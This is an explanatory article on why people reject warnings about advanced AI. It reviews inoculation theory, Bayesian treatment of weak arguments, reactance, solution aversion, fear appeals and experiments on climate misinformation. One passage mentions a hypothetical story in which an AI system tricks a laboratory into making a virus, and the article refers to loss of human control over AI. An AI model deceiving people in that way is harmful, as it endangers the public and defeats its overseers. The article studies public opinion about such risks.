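# How people come to reject warnings about advanced AI: inoculation, counter-messages and the durability of changed opinions

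## What AI-risk messages say and what it means to reject them

An AI-risk message is a warning that advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, up to human extinction. Scientists, company heads and campaign groups send such messages, and critics and politicians often respond. A counter-message is a response meant to weaken the effect of another message, and it can reach an audience before or after the original. Psychologists and political scientists have long studied how competing messages affect opinions, mostly on climate change, health and elections. Only a small part of their work deals with AI. Their findings apply whether or not the warnings about AI turn out to be correct, because the same mechanisms protect both true and false beliefs from challenge.

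### The kinds of warning

Most current warnings concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, from answering questions to writing software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorted the risks of these systems by their source. Malicious use covers using AI for fraud, cyberattacks, manipulation of opinion or the making of biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a system. Systemic risks, such as disrupted labour markets or people losing the habit of deciding for themselves, come from mass adoption, without anyone misusing the systems or the systems malfunctioning.

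People who address the public about AI risk tend to divide the subject by what the listener should fear. Some warn of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Some warn of criminals and hostile states armed with AI. Others point to harms already under way, such as scams and fake intimate images. Job loss is a present harm to someone whose employer has just replaced them and a forecast to nearly everyone else. Bengio and colleagues write that some risks are already materialising, with documented harms, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. A listener can check a warning about AI-assisted fraud against the news, but has to judge a warning about extinction by its argument or by the people making it.

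The best-known warning of extinction from AI is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released on 30 May 2023. Its *Statement on AI Risk* holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. The organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts shared the worry, so the list of names is a good part of the message.

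The sentence gives no mechanism, probability, date or remedy. That presumably made it easier for so many people to sign, but readers have to fill in these details themselves, and the word "alongside" is ambiguous. The headline of the press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than the one the signatories endorsed. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, and then asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety), its report on those answers, lists several possible readings. A respondent might take the sentence to mean that AI matters exactly as much as nuclear war, that it falls in roughly the same class, or only that it deserves some place among the risks governments attend to. The same person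 could reject the first reading and accept the last.

A person can also accept that AI is dangerous without considering it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% called extinction from AI likely but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Many of those voters accept the risk described in the 2023 statement but not, as it is worded, the conclusion that reducing it should be a priority. Some other people dismiss extinction but grant that AI poses other risks. It therefore helps to identify which part of a warning someone rejected before asking why.

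### Four things that "rejection" can mean

In the simplest case, a person hears the warning, never believes it, and keeps the opinion they already had. They may find the warning far-fetched, distrust the speaker, dislike what they would have to give up if it were true, or not be listening.

Other people do change their minds, but only temporarily, because they forget the argument or hear a counter-message that changes their minds back. Researchers use "retention" to mean the share of a message's initial effect that they can still measure later. A campaigner who surveys an audience right after a talk will count these people as persuaded, but three months later their views may be indistinguishable from those of people who didn't attend.

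A third possibility is that an earlier message made the person resistant to the warning. Inoculation means building resistance to a later message by warning people that it is coming and refuting a weakened form of it in advance. It is usually called prebunking when the person doing it regards the later message as false or manipulative. Inoculation can also be accidental, since a person who first hears a weak version of a claim may become harder to persuade when they later hear a better one. Without a record of what people heard earlier, a survey taken after the warning cannot distinguish those who were inoculated from those whom the warning would never have persuaded.

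Finally, a person may follow the argument, weigh it and disagree. The case for extinction from AI depends on systems becoming far more capable, their developers failing to control them, and nobody correcting the failure in time. Modest differences of judgement at each step compound into a large difference in the conclusion. The evidence leaves room for such differences. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and they described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can err by acting too early as well as by waiting for proof. Specialists disagree about the same matters. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an automated analysis of arguments that optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast, attributes the disagreement mainly to different causal models and forecasts, and much less to different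 moral values. In an earlier project, experts with opposing views converged little after months of structured discussion. If people who know the subject can still disagree after that much effort, a member of the public who hears the argument has not made a mistake simply by being convinced or by remaining unconvinced.

Weighing an argument and brushing it aside can look the same from outside, because someone who dismissed a warning immediately can give respectable reasons afterwards. A fairer test would be whether a stronger argument or a better-informed speaker would have changed their opinion more. A survey that asks people for their opinion only once cannot show this.

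Both those who warn about AI and their critics can persuade people and build resistance to persuasion. In the 2023 press release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told readers that "it's not too early to put guardrails in place" and reminded them that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19. This answers in advance an objection the reader may not yet have met, that AI is too primitive to worry about. It doesn't explicitly warn that somebody will try to change the reader's mind, so it is only half of an inoculation, but that warning would be easy to add. Rethink Priorities observed that advocates for AI safety often address the objections its respondents raised, and suggested that public support might benefit if those answers circulated more widely. On this evidence, each side has reason to prepare its audience against the other, though whether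 to call this prebunking depends on which side one thinks is wrong.

### How researchers measure persuasion

A survey might find that people who have heard warnings about AI worry more than people who have not. The warnings may have caused the worry, but it is just as possible that worried people look for warnings. Experimenters avoid this ambiguity through random assignment, in which chance decides who receives which message. With enough people in each group, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so a sizeable difference in their later answers must come from the message. A control group receives no message or an irrelevant one, and its answers show what people would have thought anyway.

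In a hypothetical experiment, 40% of the control group say they are concerned about AI, compared with 46% of people who read a warning and 42% of people who read the warning and then a rebuttal. The warning alone raises concern by 6 percentage points. With the rebuttal, the increase is only 2 points, so the rebuttal removes two thirds of the warning's effect.

A rise from 40% to 46% is 6 percentage points, but it is also a 15% increase on the starting figure, and anyone who wants the message to sound powerful can accurately quote the larger number. The 6 points are also a net figure. For example, 9 people in 100 may have become concerned while 3 reacted against the warning and stopped being concerned. The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because nobody answers both with and without having read the message.

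Three groups are also too few to show that the rebuttal "removed two thirds of the effect". The rebuttal may have countered the warning's argument, or it may be a cheerful text about AI that would lower anyone's concern. To find out, the experimenter needs a fourth group that reads only the rebuttal. If concern in that group were 36%, the rebuttal would lower concern by 4 points with or without the warning. The two texts would then have separate, opposite effects, and it would be misleading to say that the rebuttal undid the warning. A test of inoculation needs a fifth group, which reads the rebuttal before the warning.

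The results are also subject to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect runs from about 2 to 10 points. (If the study were repeated many times, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value.) For the 4 points that the rebuttal took away, the interval runs from slightly below zero to about 8 points. The study would therefore provide fair evidence that the warning worked, but it could not rule out that the rebuttal did nothing. With 3,000 people in each group, the interval for the rebuttal narrows to between 1.5 and 6.5 points. Counter-messages are harder to study than messages because the effect they act on is often small, and the experimenter is trying to measure a fraction of it.

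To learn whether an effect lasts, researchers survey the same people again in a follow-up. If 43% of those who read only the warning are concerned a month later, and the control group is still at 40%, then 3 of the original 6 points remain and retention is one half. Researchers must survey the control group again too, because other events can change people's concern. If a frightening news story had raised concern to 44% in the control group and 47% in the warned group, the warned group would be more concerned than on the day they read the message, but the message would account for only 3 points of that concern.

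Surveying the same people before and after, without a control group, can show that opinion changed but not why. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 American adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Compared with the same people's earlier answers, opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points, with a confidence interval from 9.0 to 16.1. The shift is real, but the survey cannot show whether campaigns, local building plans or something else caused it. On a broader question, whether AI will affect the United States for better or worse over ten years, the share expecting a negative impact barely changed. Yet the correlation between people's two answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept their place relative to everyone else. Many people had either changed their views in directions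 that cancelled out or answered a little carelessly in one of the interviews. One person who sounds worried in March and relaxed in July is therefore weak evidence that a warning has worn off, and showing that it has requires a difference between groups.

Random assignment is easy to confuse with random selection, which concerns who gets into the study. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the polling company Ipsos recruits its KnowledgePanel by drawing home addresses at random from a postal service file, and it gives a device and free internet service to households that have no connection. Panels that anyone can join don't provide the same basis for generalising to the country. An experiment on volunteers can still show that a message changed those volunteers' views, but its starting level of 40% may not hold for the country as a whole.

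A poll of a randomly selected panel is the better guide to where opinion starts in the country as a whole. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports on a KnowledgePanel survey of 2,545 adults from October 2026, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. In the same survey, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would cause human extinction.

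Those figures depend on how the questions were worded. Less than two weeks before that survey began, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, more than double the 33% in the later survey who saw a high risk of extinction. The wording can explain this gap without any change in public opinion. Quinnipiac's figure combines the "very concerned" (38%) and the "somewhat concerned" (35%), and a person can be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen without rating the risk as high. An experimenter's choice of wording likewise determines how much room a message has to change opinions. Two thirds of the audience for a warning about jobs already see a high risk, compared with one third of the audience for a warning about extinction.

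## Theories of how a person comes to resist a message

Two people who hold the same opinion can hear the same warning about AI and come away with different views. Psychologists have several theories of why one of them resists the warning. Some focus on what the person heard beforehand, others on the speaker, the proposed remedy or the fear that the warning arouses. Nearly all of these theories can explain why a warning failed, so a failure alone doesn't favor any one of them. Their predictions differ on when a warning will fail and with whom.

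### McGuire's inoculation theory

The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory around 1960. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, worked with what he called cultural truisms, beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal if possible. He assumed that people protect their beliefs mostly by avoiding opposing arguments. Someone who has done this for years is confident in the belief but unpractised at defending it, and has little to say when they can't avoid a strong attack. McGuire compared such a person to one raised in a germ-free environment. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it builds defences, and he proposed exposing people to weakened arguments so that they learn to defend their beliefs.

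Fransen (2023) divides inoculation into two steps. First, the person has to feel a threat to their belief, meaning they realise that it is open to attack, which motivates them to defend it. A speaker can bring this about by announcing that somebody will try to change their mind, or by showing them counterarguments they did not expect. A frightening warning about AI is a threat in this sense only if it also makes its audience doubt something they believed. The second step is refutation, in which the person reads some weak counterarguments together with the reasons why they fail, and so learns how to defend the belief. The counterarguments have to be strong enough to worry the person, but if they are too strong they may persuade them.

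In passive inoculation, people read a refutation that someone else wrote. In active inoculation, they see the counterargument and refute it themselves. A practised writer's refutation will usually be better than a beginner's, which favours the passive form if the same argument turns up later. Writing a refutation gives people practice, so the active form ought to help more against an argument they weren't prepared for.

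Nobody can refute every argument in advance, so protection against unforeseen ones matters a great deal. McGuire thought that refuting a counterargument protects a belief in two ways. It makes that counterargument less believable, which helps only if the same argument comes back. It also shows people that their belief is less secure than they thought, which prompts them to look for reasons to hold it, and those reasons help against any attack. In an earlier experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire refuted some counterarguments and then attacked the belief with others. The refutations still gave considerable protection.

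The 1961 experiment gave a less tidy result. McGuire had 168 students at the University of Illinois read passages about four health truisms and told them that it was a test of analytic thinking. Some passages argued for the belief, some refuted two arguments against it, and some attacked it, using either the arguments just refuted or new ones. The students then rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. These are the averages when the defence came before the attack:

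| Defence | No attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation alone almost completely blocked an attack that reused the refuted arguments, but it was useless against new ones. Adding supporting arguments restored most of the protection against new arguments. McGuire attributed refutation's failure against new arguments to timing. In the earlier experiments, at least two days passed between the defence and the attack. Here the attack followed immediately, before students who had never had to defend a truism could think of reasons for it. He predicted that protection against new arguments would first grow with time and then fade as people lost the motivation to look for reasons.

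Supporting arguments alone raised belief the most but gave it almost no protection against later counterarguments, so an immediate survey would have been a poor guide to how well people would resist them.

McGuire doubted that his findings would carry over to controversial subjects, where people already know that others disagree and don't need a shock to become interested in supporting arguments. AI is such a subject. If inoculation works there too, people who have read a refuted version of the extinction argument should change their opinions less after hearing the full argument than people who haven't. If the full argument contains new points, the difference should be larger after a few days than after a few minutes. Equal changes in both groups would count against the theory.

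### Accidental inoculation

Writers on AI safety have worried about accidental inoculation for years, often under the name "idea inoculation". They fear that a listener who gets a rushed or clumsy explanation will remember a distorted version and mistake every later explanation for it. Someone might hear that robots will wake up and hate us, and dismiss it. When a more careful speaker explains that a capable system could do great damage by pursuing a badly specified goal, without hatred or consciousness, the listener takes this for the same robot story and stops paying attention. Some writers conclude that it is better to say nothing until there is time to explain properly. Others reply that people tend to find familiar claims more believable, so even bad publicity may help.

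McGuire's theory only partly supports the worry that bad warnings make people resist better ones. A bad argument does act as the weakened virus in his vaccine analogy, and a listener who spots the flaw has carried out an active refutation. But the theory also requires threat, the feeling that one's belief is vulnerable, and a silly argument may not produce it. A person who laughs the argument off should then be about as unprepared as before. An argument that unsettles the listener for a while before they see its flaw would build more resistance.

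In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002), Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty tested whether resisting a message makes people more certain of their opinion. They gave students a message in favour of an unpopular proposal, compulsory comprehensive exams before graduation, and asked them to argue against it. Everyone received the same arguments, but the experimenters led some students to think the arguments were strong and others to think they were weak. Both groups kept their opinion of the exams. Students who believed they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of that opinion than students who had read no message, while those who believed the arguments were weak did not. In a later experiment in the series, the students who had gained certainty also resisted a second message better. Tormala and Petty's explanation is that people who see themselves resist a strong case infer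 that they are probably right, whereas resisting a weak case gives them no reason to think so.

This conflicts with the simplest version of idea inoculation. An obviously incompetent advocate should do little harm in this way, because the audience learns nothing about its own opinion from resisting him. The risk comes from a poor argument that the audience believes is the best available, perhaps because a famous scientist makes it in a prominent interview. However, the experiments concerned university exams, and the students argued back because they were told to. People scrolling past a video about AI may not bother to argue back.

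A direct test would present one group with a weak case for AI risk and another with something irrelevant, then present both with the same strong case. If the strong case moved both groups equally, the weak one would not have inoculated anybody. But a weak argument can also lower belief in a claim without creating resistance to later arguments, which is easy to mistake for inoculation.

### What a listener can infer from a weak argument

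Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found that weak evidence in favour of a claim can make people believe it less. In *When Good Evidence Goes Bad* (2011), they asked people how likely various outcomes were, including the results of public policies. Participants who first read about a cause that would make the outcome slightly more likely gave lower estimates than those who had read nothing, although people who separately judged the same evidence agreed that it counted in favour. In another experiment, weak favourable evidence made participants less willing to bet on the result of the 2010 American congressional elections.

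There are circumstances in which a weak argument is a good reason to lower one's belief. Bayes' rule gives the correct size of the change, which depends on how likely a person was to meet the evidence if the claim is true and how likely if it is false. Suppose a listener starts out 20% confident that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An expert then makes the case for it, and the case is weak. The listener thinks that a speaker like this would end up giving a weak argument with probability 0.3 if the claim were true, and with probability 0.6 if it were false, because strong arguments for false claims are harder to find. The new belief should be

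(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.06 / 0.54 ≈ 11%.

For example, if 200 of 1,000 such claims were true, speakers would defend 60 of the true claims and 480 of the 800 false ones with weak arguments. Of these 540 claims, 60 would be true, or one in nine.

The calculation is only as good as its two probabilities. They are reasonable if the speaker knows the subject, wants to convince, has enough time, and would have used a stronger argument if one existed. A job reference that praises only the candidate's handwriting is damaging because the reader assumes the referee would have mentioned more relevant strengths if there were any. The listener must also be able to tell a weak argument from a strong one, which can't be assumed in a technical field.

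A stranger on social media with thirty seconds to speak is about equally likely to give a weak argument whether the claim is true or false. With 0.6 in both places, the formula returns 20%, so the listener's belief should not change. The same holds when an opponent of the claim picks out the worst argument for it in order to mock it, since people make bad arguments for true claims as well. Listeners can also go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. If three people make the same poor argument and the listener applies the calculation three times, belief falls from 20% to 3%. But if all three copied the argument from one source, they gave the listener only one piece of evidence, and belief should have fallen only to 11%.

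Under Bayes' rule, a person who treats weak arguments as evidence against a claim must also treat better ones as evidence for it. In the example, speakers would offer a better argument for 140 of the 200 true claims and 320 of the 800 false ones, so a listener who hears one should raise the probability that the claim is true from 20% to about 30%.

The listener whose belief fell to 11% has not been inoculated. Suppose they now hear, from someone else, an argument four times as likely to be made if the claim is true as if it is false. Their belief should rise to 33%. A person who missed the weak argument would rise from 20% to 50%. The first rise is 22 percentage points and the second is 30, so an experimenter who compared points might report that the weak argument had produced resistance. In fact both people gave the new argument exactly the same weight, and they differ only in where they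 started. (If the new argument also shows that the first speaker left out the best case, the listener has reason to take back some of the earlier drop as well.)

Fernbach and colleagues think that people concentrate on the one cause they have just read about and forget the others. They ran an experiment to check whether people instead took the weak evidence as a hint that nothing stronger existed, and ruled that explanation out. If the same happens with AI, someone who reads a detailed story in which a system tricks a laboratory into making a virus may judge the danger of AI by that story alone. If the story seems far-fetched, they may then lower their estimate of the whole danger, including the risks the story left out. That is a mistake, because adding one unlikely route to disaster cannot make disaster less likely.

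### Discrediting the source

Few people can check the argument that AI could cause human extinction themselves, so they rely on the people who make it. A critic can therefore attack the speaker's competence or motives instead of answering the argument. Critics of AI companies often say that executives talk up the danger to make their products look powerful or to bring in rules that keep out smaller competitors.

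Such an attack can be fair, and Bayes' rule shows how much it should change a listener's belief. Suppose our listener at 20% thinks a researcher is three times as likely to sound the alarm if the danger is real as if it is not. The researcher's warning should then raise the listener's belief to 43%. If a critic shows that the researcher would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, for money or attention, the warning carries no information and the belief should return to 20%. A listener who drops to 10% has wrongly treated the messenger's untrustworthiness as evidence against the danger.

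Discrediting the source should therefore do the most damage to a message that depends on who endorses it, such as the Center for AI Safety's statement, and the least to one with an argument or example that the audience can check. The damage should also depend on whom the charge fits. An accusation of commercial interest fits the chief executives who signed that statement, but not a university scientist with no stake in a company. Even for the executives the charge is disputable, because firms more often play down the dangers of their products, and a listener could take an executive's warning as an admission against interest. If attacking the speaker reduced belief just as much among people who had already examined the argument and found it good, the cause would be something other than lost trust, perhaps a bad impression of the whole subject. The damage may also be temporary, since people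 sometimes forget the source of a message before its content.

### Reactance

Jack Brehm proposed in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) that people want a freedom back when they feel someone is taking it away. They get angry, look for faults in the message and may move towards the option the speaker is trying to rule out. Researchers usually provoke reactance with a message that uses controlling language, such as "you must" or "there is no excuse", and compare it with a version that gives the same reasons but leaves the choice to the reader.

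A claim that AI may cause extinction does not in itself restrict anyone's freedom, but reactance becomes likely when the speaker adds that listeners must stop using chatbots or that no reasonable person could disagree. It should be strongest among people who use AI a lot and value being able to, and it should weaken if the speaker tells listeners they can make up their own minds. The theory applies equally to critics who tell people to stop panicking. Anyone who wants to inoculate an audience can also use reactance, because warning people that campaigners are about to manipulate them may arouse reactance against the campaigners before they have spoken.

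It would count against this explanation if forceful and gentle versions of the same warning persuaded equally well, or if the forceful version did worse without making anyone feel pressured. In the second case, readers may have judged the speaker unreliable for claiming so much certainty, rather than reacting to a threat to their freedom.

### Solution aversion

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay use the term "solution aversion" for the tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes its remedy. In a study for *Solution Aversion* (2014), Americans read a scientific statement about how far temperatures would rise, along with a proposed response to climate change. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the response was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market technology. The remedy made little difference to Democrats. Similarly, supporters of gun control gave lower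 estimates of how common violent break-ins are after reading that the remedy was looser gun laws.

This inference is invalid, because the temperature in 2100 does not depend on whether a carbon tax is a good idea. But a listener does have grounds to distrust the diagnosis if the speaker has long wanted the remedy for other reasons. This second inference is source discrediting, and in practice it is hard to separate from the first.

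Solution aversion implies that people's belief in the danger of AI will depend on the remedy the speaker proposes. A warning that ends in a call to halt development should convince fewer admirers of free markets than the same warning followed by a call for private investment in safety research. People who distrust technology companies might instead find the warning less convincing when the remedy puts those companies in charge. If changing the remedy affected only support for the remedy and not belief in the risk, solution aversion would not explain why people reject the risk. Experimenters who find a difference in belief must also rule out the possibility that the remedy acted as a party cue, indicating which political side the speaker belongs to.

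### Fear without a remedy

Kim Witte's *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) set out how fear could make a message succeed or fail. On her account, a person who hears a warning first judges whether the danger is serious and likely to reach them. If they think it isn't, they lose interest. If they think it is, they become afraid and then judge whether there is a remedy that works and that they can carry out. People who see such a remedy focus on the danger and act. People who don't see one try to deal with their fear instead, by changing the subject, deciding that the speaker is exaggerating, or not thinking about the danger.

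Extinction from AI looks like an extreme case, because the danger could hardly be greater and an ordinary person has no obvious way to reduce it. If Witte is right, people should be more willing to accept the warning when it includes something they can do, such as support a bill, and this should help a frightening warning more than a mild one. The theory would fail for AI if frightening messages with no remedy raised concern and held attention just as well as those with one.

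The Center for AI Safety's statement proposes no remedy. That is a weakness under Witte's theory but a strength under solution aversion, because it gives people nothing specific to dislike.

Research on fear in general gives only limited support to the idea that frightening people makes them reject a message. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled more than a hundred papers, mostly about health. Frightening messages worked better when they told people what they could do, but on average they also worked without that advice, and the review identified no circumstances in which they backfired. Health campaigns are a favourable setting, however, because smokers know they could quit even if the poster doesn't mention it, and people warned about AI have no equivalent action to take.

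### Do people avoid extinction messages because they avoid thoughts of death?

A more specific version of the fear explanation is that warnings of extinction remind people that they will die. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give this as one reason years of such warnings have not produced a mass movement. They write as members of the AI safety community who want the public to mobilise, and they agree that AI is dangerous but object to the tactic. They expect most people to dismiss a message as blunt as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

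Their argument rests on terror management theory, which holds that people manage their fear of death by believing in something larger and more lasting than themselves, such as a religion or a nation, and by feeling that they live up to it. In the usual experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about something else unpleasant, such as dental pain. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will be harsher towards someone who criticises their country.

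The theory's implications for AI are less clear than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. According to the theory, people reminded of death will cling to the worldview they already have. Someone who puts their faith in technological progress would do so by rejecting the warning, but someone who already thinks that technology companies are reckless, or who expects the end of the world on religious grounds, could do so by accepting it. The theory therefore implies that audiences will divide, not that most people will reject the warning.

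The experimental evidence for the theory has also weakened. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated one of the classic studies in more than a dozen laboratories and could not reproduce the effect, whether or not the original researchers advised them. Defenders of the theory object that the project departed from its planned sample sizes. The dispute is unsettled, which makes the theory a weak basis for advice about AI.

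Trippenbach and colleagues do not test whether fear of death makes people push away the thought of AI extinction. They point out that few people search the internet for "AI extinction", and existential risk did worst in their own comparison of messages. But they also say that people underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers remote from their own experience. Either tendency would produce the same results without any fear of death, as would a simple judgement that extinction is unlikely. They also cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people push the thought away. These people may still not treat the risk as urgent, but that could be because they have more immediate concerns, such as paying rent.

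Two of the examples Trippenbach and colleagues give count against the claim. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, then rose with press reports of suicides linked to chatbots. These reports were about death, including a child's in the case the paper discusses, yet people looked for more information. The other example is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which they credit with moving public opinion and policy. They explain this exception by saying that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but it would mean that familiarity decides whether a message works, and that a reminder of death does not prevent it from working.

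A proper test would vary only whether the predicted outcome is death. One group could read that AI may kill everyone, and another that it may take permanent control while leaving everyone alive and comfortable, with the same reasoning, stated probability and remedy. Researchers could record how long people read, whether they ask for more, and whether death is on their minds, for instance by seeing if they complete "coff__" as "coffin" or "coffee". For the death-avoidance claim to hold, the lethal version must put more people off, mainly among those it prompted to think about death.

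## Laboratory tests of inoculation on other subjects

Psychologists have tested inoculation since the early 1960s, first on health beliefs that almost nobody disputed and later on climate change, genetically modified food and online news. In many of these experiments, it gave people at least some protection against an attack soon afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether the people it protected had become better at recognising bad arguments or had simply come to trust everything less.

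### Health truisms

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published one of the first experiments in 1961, as *The Relative Efficacy of Various Types of Prior Belief-Defense in Producing Immunity Against Persuasion*. Students prepared to defend truisms about health by reading or writing arguments for some and refutations of arguments against others. At least two days later they read essays attacking the truisms and then rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale.

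Beliefs that nobody had attacked averaged nearly 13. A single essay attacking them lowered undefended beliefs to below 7. Beliefs that students had defended with supporting arguments fell to between 7 and 8, while those they had defended by refuting counterarguments stayed above 10. Refutation therefore prevented more than half of the drop, and supporting arguments prevented very little. Reading a refutation also worked better than writing one, as one would expect when the attack reuses the arguments that the refutation answered.

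The theory is easy to test on truisms because counterarguments so readily weaken people's belief in them. Climate change is a harder case and more like AI, since most people have heard something from both sides before the experiment.

### Climate change and the scientific consensus

In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues asked whether a misleading counter-message cancels a true message, and whether inoculation can prevent this. They first surveyed 1,000 Americans about which of six counter-messages they knew best and found most convincing. The claim that scientists don't agree ranked highest. It came from a real petition, according to which more than 31,000 American scientists reject the evidence for catastrophic man-made warming.

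The researchers then asked 2,167 people recruited online what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, both before and after showing them different combinations of messages. The consensus message was a pie chart stating that 97% of climate scientists agree. The general inoculation warned that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided, and repeated that scientists hardly disagree. The detailed version added facts about the petition, such as that its signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% of them had a background in climate science.

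| What people saw | Average change in their estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A word puzzle | +0.4 |
| Consensus message | +19.7 |
| Petition | −9.0 |
| Consensus message, then petition | −0.5 |
| Consensus message, general inoculation, then petition | +6.5 |
| Consensus message, general and detailed inoculation, then petition | +12.7 |

The petition eliminated the entire effect of the consensus message. The general inoculation preserved about a third of that effect, and the detailed one about two thirds.

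People who saw both messages ended up roughly where they started, rather than about 11 points higher, as they would have if the two effects had simply added together. The petition lowered estimates by 9 points among people who had seen nothing else, but by 20 points among people who had just seen the pie chart. One explanation is that people faced with two contradictory reports trusted neither and went back to their first guess. If warnings about AI work the same way, researchers who measure a warning and a rebuttal separately will underestimate how much of the warning's effect the rebuttal can undo.

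Republicans reacted differently to the two conflicting messages, and their estimates ended up 8 points lower than before, nearly as low as if they had seen only the petition. Inoculation still worked for them, even though they were inclined to believe the counter-message. Their estimates rose by almost 11 points with the detailed version.

Both inoculations repeated the claim that scientists agree, so people in those groups heard it at least twice. No group heard it twice without also reading a warning or a refutation, which is a weakness in the design because some of the protection may have come from repetition alone. The treatments protected people's estimates of what scientists think, but did little to change what people believed about climate change itself or how much they worried about it.

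Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested inoculation against false balance, a subtler counter-message that presents climate scientists and contrarians as equals. In an experiment with 714 Americans, everyone outside the control group read a mock news article written this way. People who read only this article put scientific agreement at 63.5%, compared with 68.9% in the control group. People who first read how the tobacco industry had staged a false debate about smoking put it at 70.0%, so the inoculation cancelled the article's effect.

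However, telling people about the 97% consensus beforehand worked far better. Their estimates of it still averaged 86.1% after they read the article, and adding the inoculation did not raise them further. In the petition study, by contrast, the effect of the consensus message did not survive the petition. Cook and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the petition explicitly denied that scientists agree, while the article only implied disagreement. A plain statement of the facts may be enough when the counter-message is indirect.

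*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023), a larger experiment, found much weaker effects. It compared six short inoculations, which all opened with a warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics but drew on different psychological factors, such as scientific consensus and trust in scientists. The inoculations gave almost no protection against the disinformation, which lowered belief in climate change and made people feel more negative about acting on it. The inoculation texts were much less specific than the one about Darwin and the Spice Girls. Together with the petition study, this suggests that a general warning protects weakly and that most of the protection comes from refuting the particular claim people are about to hear.

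### Warning people about a technique

Refuting claims one by one takes a lot of work, because there are many and new ones keep appearing. An alternative is to explain a misleading technique that many claims share, so that people recognise it whenever they see it.

Cook and colleagues tried this in a second experiment, with 392 people and the same petition. Their inoculation showed an old cigarette advertisement citing the approval of 20,679 physicians, and explained that campaigners use "fake experts", people who seem qualified but know little about the subject. It did not mention the petition. The petition alone lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement from 54.5% to 44.5%. Among people who read about fake experts before seeing the petition, the average was 51.6%.

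With fewer than 100 people in each group, the apparent protection in these averages could have been due to chance. The result was clearer among people who strongly support free markets. The petition made them more doubtful about climate change, and the inoculation prevented this. When researchers repeated the experiment in Germany, where climate change divides people less, they found no effect apart from a small one among some free-market supporters.

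For *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues at Dartmouth College ran a much larger version with 3,007 Americans, about equally divided between the two main parties. They adapted the text about fake experts to cover both climate change and genetically modified food, and gave the control group an article about an airline. They also measured what people would choose to read, which earlier experimenters had ignored. Each person saw four headlines on each subject, two citing real experts and two citing people such as "science majors" or a farmer, and picked one.

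On climate change, 73.4% of the inoculated group picked a headline that cited a real expert, compared with 63.6% of the control group. On genetically modified food, the figures were 61.3% and 57.3%. Almost all of the difference came from people avoiding headlines that cited fake experts. The inoculated group rated themselves clearly less likely to click on every one of these, but mostly no more likely to click on the reliable ones.

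Inoculated people gave slightly lower accuracy ratings to one reliable headline, which reported that 90 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine considered genetically modified food safe. Chun and colleagues suspect that this was because the headline resembled the fake-expert technique. The participants had some reason for suspicion, since a Nobel Prize in physics doesn't make anyone an authority on crops, but the relevant experts also support the claim. Similarly, people who have learned to distrust long lists of impressive names may discount an open letter about AI even when many of its signatories are specialists.

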